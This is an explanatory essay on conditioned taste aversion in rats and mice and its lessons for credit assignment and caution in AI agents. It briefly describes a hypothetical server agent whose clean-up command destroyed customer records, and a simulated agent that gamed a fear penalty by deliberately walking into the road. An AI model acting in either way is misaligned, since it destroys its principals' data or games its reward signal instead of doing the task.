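A small first sample protects a rat only if the rat links the illness that follows to the food that caused it. By the time the rat feels sick, it may have eaten two other foods, explored a drain and slept, and any of these could be the cause. Rats still usually avoid the right food afterwards, which is called conditioned taste aversion. When John Garcia and two colleagues reported an example in 1955, it didn't fit the accepted rules of how animals learn.

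### Sweet water and bright, noisy water

While studying radiation at a US Navy laboratory, Garcia noticed that rats drank less from the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber than from the glass bottles in their home cages. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) reports that this made him suspect the taste of the water. He and his colleagues gave rats saccharin-sweetened water during exposure to gamma rays, and the rats then avoided saccharin for weeks.

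Most psychologists studying learning at the time were behaviourists. They held that an animal links two events only if they occur close together in time and are paired repeatedly. They also thought any sight, sound, smell or taste would work equally well as a signal. Gradowski's *From fringe to mainstream* describes how Garcia's work came to contradict all three principles. It contradicted the need for repetition first, because the rats in the 1955 study had learned from one exposure, although Garcia did not point out this contradiction in print for another decade.

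Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested whether all signals work equally well as warnings. Thirsty rats licked a spout that gave them saccharin-flavoured water, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. Some of the rats then became ill from radiation or a lithium injection, while others received electric shocks to their feet. After several sessions, the researchers tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but drank water accompanied by the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

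The reversal rules out two simpler explanations. If the taste had been easier to notice than the light and noise, the shocked rats would have avoided it too. If illness had been a harsher punishment than shock, the sick rats would have avoided the light and noise as well. Domjan adds that the shocked rats were as selective as the sick ones, so the result is as much about shock as about illness.

But the experiment had no control groups. A sick rat might be briefly wary of any new taste, and a shocked rat of any new light or noise, without having linked the taste to the illness or the light and noise to the shock. Domjan and Van Miller found that illness made rats warier of a new taste 35 minutes after the injection but not six hours after it. Shock made them warier of a new light or noise only immediately afterwards.

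In 1981 Miller and Domjan published an experiment with results that these effects could not explain. In a single session, each rat was exposed to either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by illness, shock or a harmless injection. The next day, the experimenters made the shocked rats ill and shocked the rats that had been ill, so both groups had experienced both punishments. Four days later, rats almost completely avoided the light if shock had followed it, and saccharin if illness had followed it. They showed no sign of having linked light with illness or saccharin with shock.

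Animals can still learn to avoid a dangerous food by its colour or smell if a taste comes with it. *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* (Garcia, 1981) describes an experiment by Linda Brett in which hawks ate a black mouse and then received a toxic injection. Afterwards they rejected both black and white mice. But when the black mouse also had a distinctive taste, the hawks retreated from the next black mouse on sight and kept eating white ones. Taste also helped rats learn to avoid smells. A 30-minute delay before the illness prevented an aversion to a smell on its own, but if the smell had come with a taste, even a two-hour delay made no difference.

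### How far back the cause can lie

In another 1966 study, Garcia, Frank Ervin and Koelling gave rats sweet water and then, after various delays, injected them with a drug that causes nausea. Delays of up to 30 minutes had little effect on how strongly the rats later avoided the sweet water, although behaviourists had expected learning to fail if the consequence came more than a few seconds late.

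A year later, James Smith and David Roll tested much longer delays, as Spector (2019) describes in *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday*. Thirsty rats learned to drink their water in 20 minutes each day. On one day they got saccharin solution instead, and each group then received about three minutes of X-rays after a delay of 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 6 or 12 hours. Control groups went through the same routine without the radiation. A day later, all the rats could choose between saccharin and water for 48 hours.

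Rats still avoided saccharin somewhat after a 12-hour delay, but the statistical evidence was marginal. With sugar solution instead of saccharin, the longest delay that produced a clear aversion was six hours. Six hours is therefore a safer figure to quote than the well-known 12, and it is still thousands of times longer than the theory allowed.

Many psychologists did not believe Garcia's findings. Gradowski reports that a researcher who had spent years on delayed reinforcement called them "no more likely than birdshit in a cuckoo clock". Leading journals rejected both of Garcia's 1966 papers. He later joked that journal editors were neophobic, because they tended to reject his first paper on a finding and accept the next.

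Some suspected that the taste might linger in the rat's mouth or come back up from its stomach, so that the rat was still tasting the food when it fell ill. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, cite several studies showing that learning does not depend on an aftertaste. They also discuss Samuel Revusky's suggestion that rats can learn over long delays because few other possible causes come up. If rats link illness only to tastes, and they taste very little between a meal and the illness, they have little to link it to except that meal. Kalat and Rozin partly accept this, but it implies that a rat that tastes nothing else should learn after any delay, and in fact the aversion is weaker after longer delays even then. They argue that this is because the rat gradually learns during the delay that the food is safe.

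Rats can also learn from delayed benefits. When Garcia's group gave thiamine-deficient rats sweet water and then injected them with the vitamin, the rats drank more of the sweet water from then on. Delaying the injection by 30 minutes again had little effect.

### Why the new food gets the blame

If an animal can link illness to food it ate several hours earlier, more than one meal could be the cause. In 1967 Revusky and Erwin Bedarf gave rats both a familiar food and a new one before making them ill. The rats developed a much stronger aversion to the new food. Kalat and Rozin report that this happens even when the rat eats the familiar food closer to the illness. This was further evidence against the principle of closeness in time, which predicts a stronger aversion to the later food.

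Animals can also learn to avoid familiar foods, though. Garcia lists aversions to familiar foods or prey in rats, coyotes, hawks and children. In the 1955 experiment, rats that had drunk plain water while being irradiated later avoided water. Garcia wanted to report this, but his colleague Donald Kimeldorf persuaded him that reviewers would have enough trouble believing the saccharin result.

### Three foods and one illness

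These experiments suggest that a rat starts with three assumptions about illness: food causes it, the food may have been eaten hours earlier, and the newest food is the most likely cause. Each assumption rules out some possible causes or makes them less likely, so the rat can learn from very little evidence.

Suppose a rat eats a new berry at 8 p.m., some cheese at 10 p.m. and its usual grain at 11:30 p.m., then falls ill at midnight. It has eaten the cheese twice before without harm and the grain hundreds of times. Before the illness, a reasonable estimate of the chance that each food was harmful might be 10 percent for the berry, 2 percent for the cheese and 0.1 percent for the grain, which could have spoiled. Suppose also that a harmful food is twice as likely to cause illness after half an hour as after four hours. Multiplying the chance of harm by the weight for timing gives each food's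 share of the blame, assuming that only one food was responsible:

| Food | Time before illness | Chance of harm | Weight for timing | Product | Share of blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berry | 4 hours | 10% | 0.5 | 0.050 | 77% |
| Cheese | 2 hours | 2% | 0.7 | 0.014 | 21.5% |
| Grain | 30 minutes | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 1.5% |

If the rat went by timing alone, it would put the largest share of the blame, 45 percent, on the grain, and might give up its staple food and keep eating the berry. If it considered only the last minute, it would blame none of the three.

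The assumption that illness comes from food matters just as much. Suppose the rat had also noticed 20 new sights and sounds that evening and suspected each of them as much as the berry. The berry's share of the suspicion would drop from 77 percent to about 5 percent, and the rat would need many more illnesses to find the cause.

The rat can also use these shares to decide what to eat next. If a food would raise the rat's intake by 10 percent, the highest acceptable risk from the earlier calculations is about 9 percent for a full meal and 63 percent for a taste. The berry is now too dangerous even to taste. The cheese is too dangerous for a full meal, but the rat could go back to nibbling it.

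Rats could get much the same result without arithmetic by following a rule such as "after nausea, dislike recent flavours, especially new ones". Garcia's observations suggest that they do come to dislike the flavour. A rat that has been ill after a flavour gapes, retches and rubs its chin on the floor, whereas a rat that has learned that a flavour signals a shock only avoids it.

### How a mouse's brain links a flavour to a later illness

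None of these experiments explained how a brain connects two events so far apart. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) studied this question in mice in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*. They gave the mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was new to some of them and which the others had drunk on each of the previous four days. Thirty minutes after the drink, the researchers injected lithium chloride to make the mice ill. Two days later, the mice that had been new to the flavour strongly avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water.

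Zimmerman and colleagues then mapped which cells across the whole brain had been active while the mice drank, while they were ill and when they tasted the flavour again. Only a network in the amygdala, a region involved in learning about threats, was more active for the new flavour than for the familiar one at all three stages. The difference was especially clear in the central amygdala.

The researchers considered three ways in which this region might link a flavour to a later illness. The cells that respond to the flavour might stay active until the illness begins. The illness might reactivate the same cells. Or it might activate different cells, which join the memory later. The researchers implanted probes that recorded an average of 138 individual cells in the central amygdala of each mouse.

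While the mice drank, 34 percent of these cells responded to the new flavour and 11 percent to water. Nearly all of them became less active when drinking ended, which counts against the idea that they stay active. Half an hour later, the researchers used light to stimulate cells in the hindbrain that normally signal illness. This strongly reactivated the cells that had responded to the flavour and had little effect on the rest. Lithium chloride had the same effect, except in mice whose illness-signalling cells the researchers had destroyed. Those mice also learned less well.

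The reactivation appears to strengthen the memory. The flavour cells that responded most to the illness signal also responded more strongly to the flavour when the mouse next drank it. When a mouse drank a new flavour and stayed well, these cells' response declined, and the pattern of activity for the flavour became more like the pattern for plain water.

This is good evidence for reactivation, but it doesn't establish how precise the process is. The mice could choose between one new flavour and water, so the experiment does not show how the brain would choose between two new foods. The delay was also only 30 minutes.

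Something must mark the flavour cells until the illness signal arrives, so that the signal affects the right cells. Zimmerman and colleagues call this mark an eligibility trace, because it leaves recently active cells eligible for change when the outcome arrives. They found that a new flavour, but not a familiar one, raised the activity of the enzyme protein kinase A in the central amygdala for tens of seconds, and they suggest that this starts longer-lasting changes. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026), in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, identify another candidate, the signalling chemical acetylcholine. Hindbrain cells release it into the central amygdala both when a mouse drinks something new and when it later feels ill. Acetylcholine makes cells there more responsive and helps the mouse learn the aversion. The two mechanisms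 could well work together.

### Aversions to harmless foods

The three assumptions lead to mistakes when something other than food causes the illness. The psychologist Martin Seligman came down with stomach flu a few hours after eating steak with béarnaise sauce. He knew the flu was to blame, but the sauce disgusted him for years, though the plates he had eaten from did not.

In 1978 Ilene Bernstein showed that children having chemotherapy can form such aversions. She randomly assigned young patients to groups before drug treatment that caused nausea. Some ate an unusual ice cream called Mapletoff, flavoured with maple and black walnut, and others played with a toy, according to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a series on landmark papers about eating and drinking. Bernstein's *Development of food aversions during illness* reports that the children who had eaten the ice cream were much less willing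 to eat it some weeks later. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than asking patients which foods they have gone off, because a patient may go off a food for many reasons.

Interviews give a better idea of how common these aversions are. Degeorge (2023) interviewed 100 patients for *The prevalence of conditioned taste aversions in cancer patients receiving chemotherapy*, and 42 reported aversions to a total of 103 foods. Around half of these aversions had spread to other foods with similar tastes, smells or textures. Healthy people have food aversions too. Bernstein cites two surveys in which 65 and 57 percent of college students reported them, and suggests that getting drunk for the first time may be partly responsible.

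A false aversion usually does a wild rat little harm. Under the one-trial rule, a rat should give up a food that would raise its intake by 1 percent if the next meal of it has more than about a 1 percent chance of being fatal. Most of the foods it rejects at that level will be harmless, but with each mistake it loses only about 1 percent of what it could have eaten.

The mistake becomes harmful when the animal cannot easily replace the food. Degeorge's patients most often went off meat, fish, poultry and other sources of protein, which people weakened by cancer badly need. An animal that eats only one food could starve if it learned to avoid it. In 2003 John Ratcliffe, Brock Fenton and Bennett Galef reported that common vampire bats, which live entirely on blood, did not learn to avoid a flavour that had preceded illness, although bats with more varied diets did. One would expect this if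 the harm done by false aversions had shaped the evolution of this kind of learning.

### Assigning blame in artificial agents

In computer science, temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action led to a result. One standard tool for this is the eligibility trace. The training procedure marks each action when the agent takes it, and the mark fades with every later step. When a reward or penalty arrives, each action gets a share in proportion to its remaining mark.

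This method blames recent actions more than older ones, as a rat would if it went by timing alone. If the mark fades by 1 percent per step, 37 percent of it remains after 100 steps and 0.004 percent after 1,000. Slower fading would preserve the blame for old actions but also spread it over everything the agent had done since.

In 2019 Chia-Chun Hung and colleagues at DeepMind found a way around this that resembles reactivation in the amygdala. They gave an agent a searchable memory of its past. If the agent strongly recalled an earlier moment while carrying out a later task, the training procedure passed credit back to that moment, skipping the steps in between. The agent could then learn, for example, to go and look at a coloured square that would be useful only after a long spell of collecting apples. But it needed a great many practice runs to learn this, while a rat can learn to avoid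 a food after a single illness.

The server agent needs to learn from one failure too. Suppose the owner finds on Friday that the customer records are missing, and the agent has run 10,000 commands since Monday. Spread evenly, the blame would come to 0.01 percent for each command. The rat's assumptions suggest how to narrow the search:

1. Consider only the kinds of action that can cause this kind of harm. Perhaps 40 of the commands could have deleted data.
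2. Go back as far as the harm could have begun, which is the last time anyone saw the records.
3. Start with whatever was new. Perhaps the agent ran two of the 40 for the first time that week.

The newest command still may not be the cause, because a familiar command such as the clean-up can do harm when the database program is down. The agent should therefore look for new circumstances as well as new commands. A rat can test its suspicion only by eating the berry again, but if the company has an old copy of the server, the agent can run each suspect command there under the same conditions and see which one deletes the records.

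### Intrinsic fear

Even an agent that has identified the cause may forget it. In 2016 Zachary Lipton and colleagues described how this happens in a deep Q-network, a type of agent then standard for video games. The agent learns from a store of its recent experiences. Once it has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops collecting new examples, and the old ones drop out of the store. The network then gradually forgets what it learned, and the agent repeats the mistake. A rat's aversion lasts much better. Garcia cites rats that showed no apparent loss of aversion when they first tasted the flavour again a month after their illness.

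Lipton and colleagues added a second network, which they called intrinsic fear. It learned from a separate, lasting store of situations that had come shortly before catastrophes and a store of safe ones. It estimated the chance that a catastrophe would follow any new situation within a certain number of steps. The training procedure multiplied this chance by a chosen weight and subtracted the result from the value of the action that led to that situation. With a weight of 2 and an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the action's value would fall by 1.6.

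In simple control tasks and Atari games, agents with intrinsic fear had fewer catastrophes than ordinary ones. But the fear network could not learn until the agent had failed, and it needed many failures to become accurate, so the method suits simulations. Mice in a maze learned to avoid a robot after one blast of air, but they started with an inherited wariness.

### Learning from supplied examples of danger

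Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried to prevent those first deaths. They took their idea from how parents teach children to fear a hot stove. Their agent had to reach a goal by walking along a simulated pavement. Stepping into the road ended the attempt but carried no penalty, so an ordinary learning algorithm had no direct sign that the road was bad.

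The researchers supplied 38 short sequences of images in which an agent approached the road within three steps, and 38 in which it moved in other directions. A neural network with an added memory learned to tell the two kinds apart. As the agent walked, the network compared its last three views with the stored ones. If they resembled an approach to the road closely enough, the agent received a penalty. The researchers varied how close the resemblance had to be, and with a lower threshold, more views triggered the penalty.

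These are averages over five training runs of 1,000 attempts each. An attempt lasted at most 150 steps, and the agent earned a higher reward for reaching the goal sooner.

| Agent | Steps per attempt | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear, low threshold (0.25) | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear, middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear, high threshold (0.95) | 108 | 0.001 |
| Fear based on single images | 61 | 0.000 |

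With a low or middle threshold, the agent lasted 12 to 18 percent longer than an agent without fear. But all the agents reached the goal very rarely or never. Earlier methods that started from a known good strategy had an average reward of 0.769. These figures don't support Sanchez and colleagues' claim that their agent can solve such environments. They do show that an agent can learn some avoidance from a few dozen examples of a danger, without being penalised for its own deaths.

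The agent whose fear was based on single images received a small penalty at almost every step, wherever it went. Ending the attempt was the only way to stop the penalties, so the agent learned to end it sooner by walking into the road. A fear signal has to be weaker in safe places than in dangerous ones, or it gives the agent no reason to stay in the safe ones.

The method also requires somebody to know about the danger in advance and record what approaching it looks like. That is easy for a road, but nobody can supply 38 examples of a disaster that has never happened. Sanchez and colleagues themselves advise against using such methods in critical infrastructure, because a badly chosen threshold could make an agent take unexpected risks.

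### Written records of past failures

An agent built on a language model can learn from a single failure in a simpler way, by writing down what went wrong and reading the note next time. In 2023 Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced Reflexion, in which an agent that fails a task writes a short comment on its mistake and reads it before trying again. The model itself does not change. The agents improved over repeated attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulation, question answering and programming. In the same year, Andrew Zhao and colleagues had an agent compare its failed and successful attempts, draw general rules from them and apply those rules to new tasks. Many coding agents now begin each session by reading a file of notes about the project.

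Reflexion's agents could retry the task they had failed, but the server agent has already deleted the only copy of the records, so its note can only help prevent another loss. To do that, it has to describe the cause at the right level of detail. "Be careful with clean-up commands" is too vague to change what the agent does. "Never run this command" would be a false aversion in most circumstances. A better note would be that the command deletes a database's volume if the database program has crashed, so the agent must check for a crash and make a copy first.

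The agent also has to find out that it failed. A rat feels ill even if it isn't paying attention, but an agent whose session ended on Monday can't see that data turned out to be missing on Friday. The owner, a monitoring program or some other observer has to add the outcome to the record. The record must also survive the failure, so the company should not keep it on the server that the agent might wipe.

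### How one copy's failure can teach the rest

Unlike a rat that dies of poisoning, an AI agent can pass on the lesson even from a total loss if someone outside the damaged system has a record of what led to it. A company can send a warning to every copy within minutes. It can also use the record to train the next version of the model, which takes longer but doesn't depend on each copy finding and reading the warning.

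Suppose copies of the server agent work for 10,000 companies, and the clean-up command would destroy the records of one company in every 100. If each copy runs the command once and no copy learns from the others, about 100 companies lose their records. Now suppose the copies run the command at 50 companies an hour and stop when they are warned about the first loss. About one more company will lose its records if it takes two hours to notice the loss and send the warning, and about 84 more will if it takes a week.

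Sharing warnings also makes a false aversion more harmful. When one rat rejects a harmless berry, the rest of the colony goes on eating it. But a mistaken warning could stop all 10,000 copies from using a harmless command, and none of them would gather the evidence to correct it. It would be sensible to send out the warning at once as a temporary ban, reproduce the failure on an isolated copy of the server, and then replace the ban with a narrower rule.

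Robotaxis have already shown both the risk and the benefit. In December 2023, a driverless car run by Waymo hit a pickup truck in Phoenix that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software and wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and the second car had learned nothing from the first crash. Waymo then corrected the software and by mid-January had updated the whole fleet, including cars that had never encountered a pickup towed that way.

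## Deciding when caution can end

Most unfamiliar foods are harmless, so a rat that samples one usually has to learn from not getting sick. It wastes good food if it stays wary for too long, but a slow poison may still kill it if it relaxes too early.

### How a taste becomes safe

Fear of a new taste fades quickly. In *Increased N-Ethylmaleimide-Sensitive Factor Expression in Amygdala and Perirhinal Cortex during Habituation*, rats drank less of an unfamiliar saccharin solution on the first day than on any of the next five.

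One harmless drink of a solution also weakens the aversion a rat learns if it becomes ill after drinking that solution again. Kalat and Rozin gave some rats a sugar solution on one day, others on three days and the rest only water. They then let every rat drink the solution briefly, and half an hour later they put lithium chloride into its stomach to make it ill. One earlier drink reduced the aversion about as much as three did. With a milk-protein solution, one drink worked about as well as seven, and a drink three weeks earlier worked about as well as one the day before. Each group had only about ten rats, so the experiments could have missed modest differences.

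Rats learn a weaker aversion to a taste when illness follows it after a longer delay. They can remember a taste for three weeks, so they have not forgotten it after four hours, which contradicts the traditional explanation that the memory of the taste fades.

Kalat and Rozin tested this explanation against their own, which was that the rat gradually learns the taste is safe. They gave some rats the same new solution twice, four hours and half an hour before a single poisoning. If fading memory were the cause, the second drink would have refreshed the memory, and these rats should have learned at least as strong an aversion as rats that drank only half an hour before. They learned a weaker one in all four versions of the experiment. Their aversion was about as weak as that of rats that drank only four hours before. The strength of the aversion depended on how long before the poisoning the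 rat had first tasted the solution.

Kalat and Rozin could not rule out that the rats had learned only to ignore the taste because it predicted nothing. *Flavor preexposure and "learned safety"* (Siegel, 1974) reports experiments on 131 rats that count against this explanation. A single exposure to a flavour slowed later aversion learning. If no illness followed, the exposure also made rats prefer the flavour, and the preference lasted 24 days. Learning to ignore the flavour would not explain this preference.

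### Animals that refuse a food for months

An animal that has stopped fearing a food may still not eat it. *Dietary Conservatism* (Preston, 2023) describes four stages that Nicola Marples and David Kelly identified in wild birds in 1999. At first a bird only looks at the new food. Then it touches and tastes the food, and occasionally eats some. Later it eats the food regularly, but only after the familiar food has run out. Finally it eats both equally readily. Neophobia is the first stage, and dietary conservatism is a long delay in the stages after it.

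The delay before an animal accepts a new food varies widely. Some of Marples and Brakefield's quail still refused a new food after 45 minutes of exposure spread over several trials. Some wild birds took months to accept one, and one blackbird refused a new food for more than two years.

Biologists sort animals into adventurous consumers and dietary conservatives, often with a test that imitates natural selection. The researcher offers 20 prey items, 19 of a familiar colour and one of a new colour, and stops the trial when the animal has eaten half. The next 20 items have the same proportion of each colour as the survivors. If an animal eats only familiar prey, the number of new-coloured items doubles each time, reaching 16 of the 20 after four trials. An adventurous animal usually eats the new colour to extinction early on.

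Preston's review collects the results of this and other tests:

| Animal | Number tested | Share classed as conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Blue tit | 11 | 82% |
| Robin | 10 | 80% |
| Three-spined stickleback (two studies) | 112 | 29% |
| Great tit | 17 | 24% |
| Common frog | 19 | 16% |
| Laboratory mouse | 40 | 15% |
| Guppy | 86 | 10% |
| Molly (a tropical fish) | 80 | 5% |

Every vertebrate population in the review contained both kinds of eater. Only one of the 42 invertebrates, a ladybird larva, behaved conservatively. The percentages don't allow a reliable comparison between species, because the samples of birds were tiny and the tests used different cut-offs. The selection test also sorts every animal into one of two classes, whereas some longer tests found a continuous range.

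Nobody has shown why conservative eaters persist when they pass up so much good food. They may avoid more poisons. A 2014 study tested this by comparing sticklebacks with tropical fish, which the researchers expected to face more toxic prey. The tropical fish were less conservative, but they came from shops, and Preston found no substantial evidence that toxic prey are more common in the tropics. Conservative animals may also feed more efficiently because they specialise. In one experiment, both conservative and less conservative birds ate only familiar prey when a predator was near, which suggests that familiar food is quicker to deal with.

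Experience can make a cautious eater more adventurous. In *Deactivation of dietary wariness through experience of novel food*, Marples, Quinlan and colleagues (2007) gave domestic chicks crumbs of an unfamiliar colour. A little experience was enough to make them peck at food of any other new colour, but they needed much more before they would add such food to their diet. They also had to have handled the training food themselves before they would start eating the new food, whereas watching other chicks was enough to start them pecking.

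Restoring the chicks' wariness was much easier than removing it. According to Preston, a single bad-tasting crumb of a familiar colour brought back both the fear and the longer refusal. The life-dinner principle would favour this imbalance.

### Twelve brave mice and nine timid ones

In 2022 Korleki Akiti and colleagues put an unfamiliar but harmless object near a corner of an arena that their mice already knew. All the mice first approached it cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Some later let their tails come closer to the object than their noses, a sign of confidence. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, sorted the 26 mice into three groups and built a model to explain the differences:

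- Twelve brave mice switched to confident visits, spent a lot of time at the object, then lost interest.
- Five intermediate mice also became confident but kept visiting at a steady rate.
- Nine timid mice never became confident. They went on making cautious visits, usually less often as time passed.

In the model, a mouse at the object imagines that a predator may detect it. Each visit lasts two, three or four turns, or about 0.75 to 3.75 seconds of real time. The mouse expects the hazard to rise the longer it stays, as if the predator were gradually noticing it, and to return to its starting level when it retreats. This explains why even brave mice come and go. In the waiting model of Sherratt and colleagues, by contrast, the danger seems smaller with every second that nothing happens.

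The first turn carries no hazard. Each later turn *j* adds some danger *θ<sub>j</sub>*, and the hazard at turn *t* is

*h<sub>t</sub>* = 1 − (1 − *θ*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *θ*<sub>3</sub>) … (1 − *θ<sub>t</sub>*).

The mouse does not know these values. It starts with a prior for each one, which has a mean (how dangerous the mouse expects that turn to be) and a spread (how ready it is to change its mind). Two counts can describe each prior, *a* for imagined detections and *b* for imagined escapes, so that the mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If a turn passes without detection, the mouse adds 1 to *b* for that turn and for every earlier one. Small starting counts make a prior flexible, as with the chick whose belief rested on only two encounters.

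Suppose a brave and a timid mouse both expect turn 2 to add a danger of 25 percent. The brave mouse starts with counts of 1 and 3, the timid one with 10 and 30. They also differ in how much danger they expect turn 3 to add. Each then makes ten safe visits of two turns:

| | Brave mouse | Timid mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Danger added by turn 2, before | 1/4 = 25% | 10/40 = 25% |
| Danger added by turn 2, after | 1/14 = 7% | 10/50 = 20% |
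| Danger added by turn 3, before and after | 10% | 40% |
| Hazard at turn 3, before | 32.5% | 55% |
| Hazard at turn 3, after | 16% | 52% |

The brave mouse can now reasonably try staying for a third turn. If nothing happens, it learns about turn 3 too, and a fourth turn soon looks acceptable. The timid mouse would need 100 safe visits to lower its estimate for turn 2 as far as the brave mouse did in ten. Even after a million visits of two turns, its estimate of the hazard at turn 3 would be at least 40 percent, because it would never have stayed long enough to test that turn.

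### What draws a mouse back

A mouse that cared only about danger would never leave its corner. Shen and Dayan therefore give it a store of curiosity, *G*, which starts at *G*<sub>0</sub>. On each turn at the object, the mouse expects an informational reward equal to a fraction *ω* of the store, and the store shrinks by the same amount. It also refills by a fixed amount *f* per turn, as if the mouse were forgetting what it had found or suspected that the object might have changed:

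new *G* = the smaller of (1 − *ω*)*G* + *f* and *G*<sub>0</sub>.

For example, if the store starts at 10, *ω* is 0.11 and *f* is 0.1, the first turn is worth 1.1. After ten turns at the object, the store is down to about 3.7, and another turn is worth only 0.41. A cautious approach gathers 89 percent as much information as a confident one from the same store, but gives the mouse a better chance of escaping if a predator appears.

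The outcome depends on whether the mouse's estimate of danger or its curiosity falls faster. In a brave mouse, the estimated danger falls first, so the mouse switches to long, confident visits until there is little left to learn. In a timid mouse, curiosity falls first, so the mouse waits in safety until its curiosity recovers, then makes another short visit and learns little.

The model predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually approach the object with confidence, because all their evidence suggests it is safe. Akiti's experiment ended too soon to test this. Shen and Dayan expect that forcing a timid mouse to spend time at the object would make it confident sooner.

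### Pessimism or aversion to risk?

A mouse in the model may also be timid because it is averse to risk, which Shen and Dayan measure with conditional value at risk (CVaR). Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, write it for a continuous range of outcomes *Z* as

CVaR<sub>*α*</sub>(*Z*) = the average of *Z* over its worst fraction *α*.

With *α* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *α* approaches 0, only the worst possible outcome counts.

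Suppose a visit is worth 1 if all goes well and −10 if a predator attacks, which happens 5 percent of the time. The average over all outcomes is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so a mouse with *α* = 1 should go. A mouse with *α* = 0.2 considers only the worst fifth of outcomes. A quarter of those are attacks, so their average is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 10 = −1.75, and the mouse should stay away.

A mouse that was not averse to risk but believed the chance of attack was 25 percent would get the same figure, −1.75. Someone watching the two mice stay away could not tell which was pessimistic and which was averse to risk. Shen and Dayan had the same difficulty with the real mice. They could fit a timid mouse with either a more pessimistic prior or a lower *α*. They could also fit all 26 mice about equally well without aversion to risk, by varying only the priors. Varying only *α* did not work, because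 some mice seemed to consider medium visits safe and long ones dangerous.

The difference would show after a great deal of learning. If both mice knew by then that attacks happened 1 percent of the time, the former pessimist would act on that figure, while the mouse with *α* = 0.2 would still act as if it were 5 percent.

Shen and Dayan's version, nested CVaR, reapplies the same *α* at every step, which can make an agent far more timid than its designer intended. With *α* = 0.1, an agent treats a one-in-ten chance of disaster as a certainty. If disaster requires two one-in-ten chances in a row, its real probability is 1 percent, but the agent still treats it as certain. Gagne and Dayan give an example in which such an agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

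The model's fit to the mice is only modest evidence for it. Shen and Dayan used nine adjustable parameters to fit four or five summary figures of each mouse's behaviour, so a close match was likely. Akiti and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation. Each mouse starts with a different level of expected threat, set by dopamine in one part of the brain, and adjusts it by trial and error without planning ahead. Destroying the dopamine cells that supply this region made mice bolder, which supports their explanation, but it does not explain why timid mice keep coming back or why visits grow longer.

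### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) showed that an agent that repeats what has worked and drops what has not becomes biased against risky and novel options, even if it has no dislike of risk or novelty. The paper called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

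Suppose an unfamiliar option yields a gain of 3 or a loss of 1 with equal probability, for an average gain of 1, while the familiar option always yields 0. Each agent keeps choosing the new option until its own average falls below zero. Half the agents lose on the first try and never return. A few more quit after a later run of losses, so about 54 percent permanently reject the better option. If the new option instead yields a gain of 1 or a loss of 3 with equal probability, agents that win at first keep choosing it, but all of them eventually find out that it is bad. Like Berger-Tal and Avgar's optimists, these agents correct overestimates but never test underestimates.

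Unlike the burnt cat, the timid mice had no bad experience with the object, but avoiding it still kept them from finding out they were wrong. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to agents that choose a disliked option less often instead of dropping it, which is closer to what the mice did.

Denrell and March found that learning more slowly, less precisely or with a worse memory reduces the bias, because it makes an agent readier to retry a rejected option. But the agent also stays longer with options that really are bad. Similarly, in Shen and Dayan's model, a mouse's curiosity refills and sends it back to an object it had given up on. An artificial agent could schedule such retests, but it should limit them to actions it can undo or try on a copy, because never retrying an option is better than risking a fatal mistake.

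### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the server agent has run its clean-up command many times without losing any data. The evidence that this provides has a simple limit:

1. If the command fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.
2. Find the *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. If the real failure rate were any higher, so long a clean record would be even less likely.
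3. The answer is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is a 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate:

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With $1,000 to gain and $1 million to lose, the agent would need about 3,000 clean runs to show from its record alone that the risk is below the acceptable 0.1 percent. If a backup cut the possible loss to $2,000, the acceptable risk would rise to 33 percent, and eight clean runs would be enough.

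The owner also has to consider how long the permission will last. Suppose she begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely, which is the same as starting with counts of 1 and 1 in the mouse model. After 3,000 clean runs, she should still expect a 25 percent chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000. To bring that down to 5 percent, she would need about 19,000 clean runs.

A single rat could not collect this much evidence about a food, but copies of an agent can pool their results. If 10,000 copies each tested the command once on an isolated replica of a server, they would have 10,000 results in a day. Knowing how a command works can also replace many trials. An engineer who has read the program and seen that it cannot touch a database doesn't need 3,000 runs to trust it.

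When harm can take time to appear, an agent should wait before counting a run as safe. If a server's owner usually takes a week to notice missing records, this morning's successful runs should not count as safe until next week. Rats seem to allow for such delays, since they take hours to learn that a taste is safe.

### When safety does not carry over

The rule of three assumes that future runs resemble past ones. If the database program was working during all 3,000 runs, they provide no direct evidence about what the command does after a crash. If three of the 3,000 happened to follow a crash, the upper limit for runs after a crash is 63 percent. An agent should keep separate counts for circumstances that could change the result, because a combined count would hide how few runs tested the rare ones.

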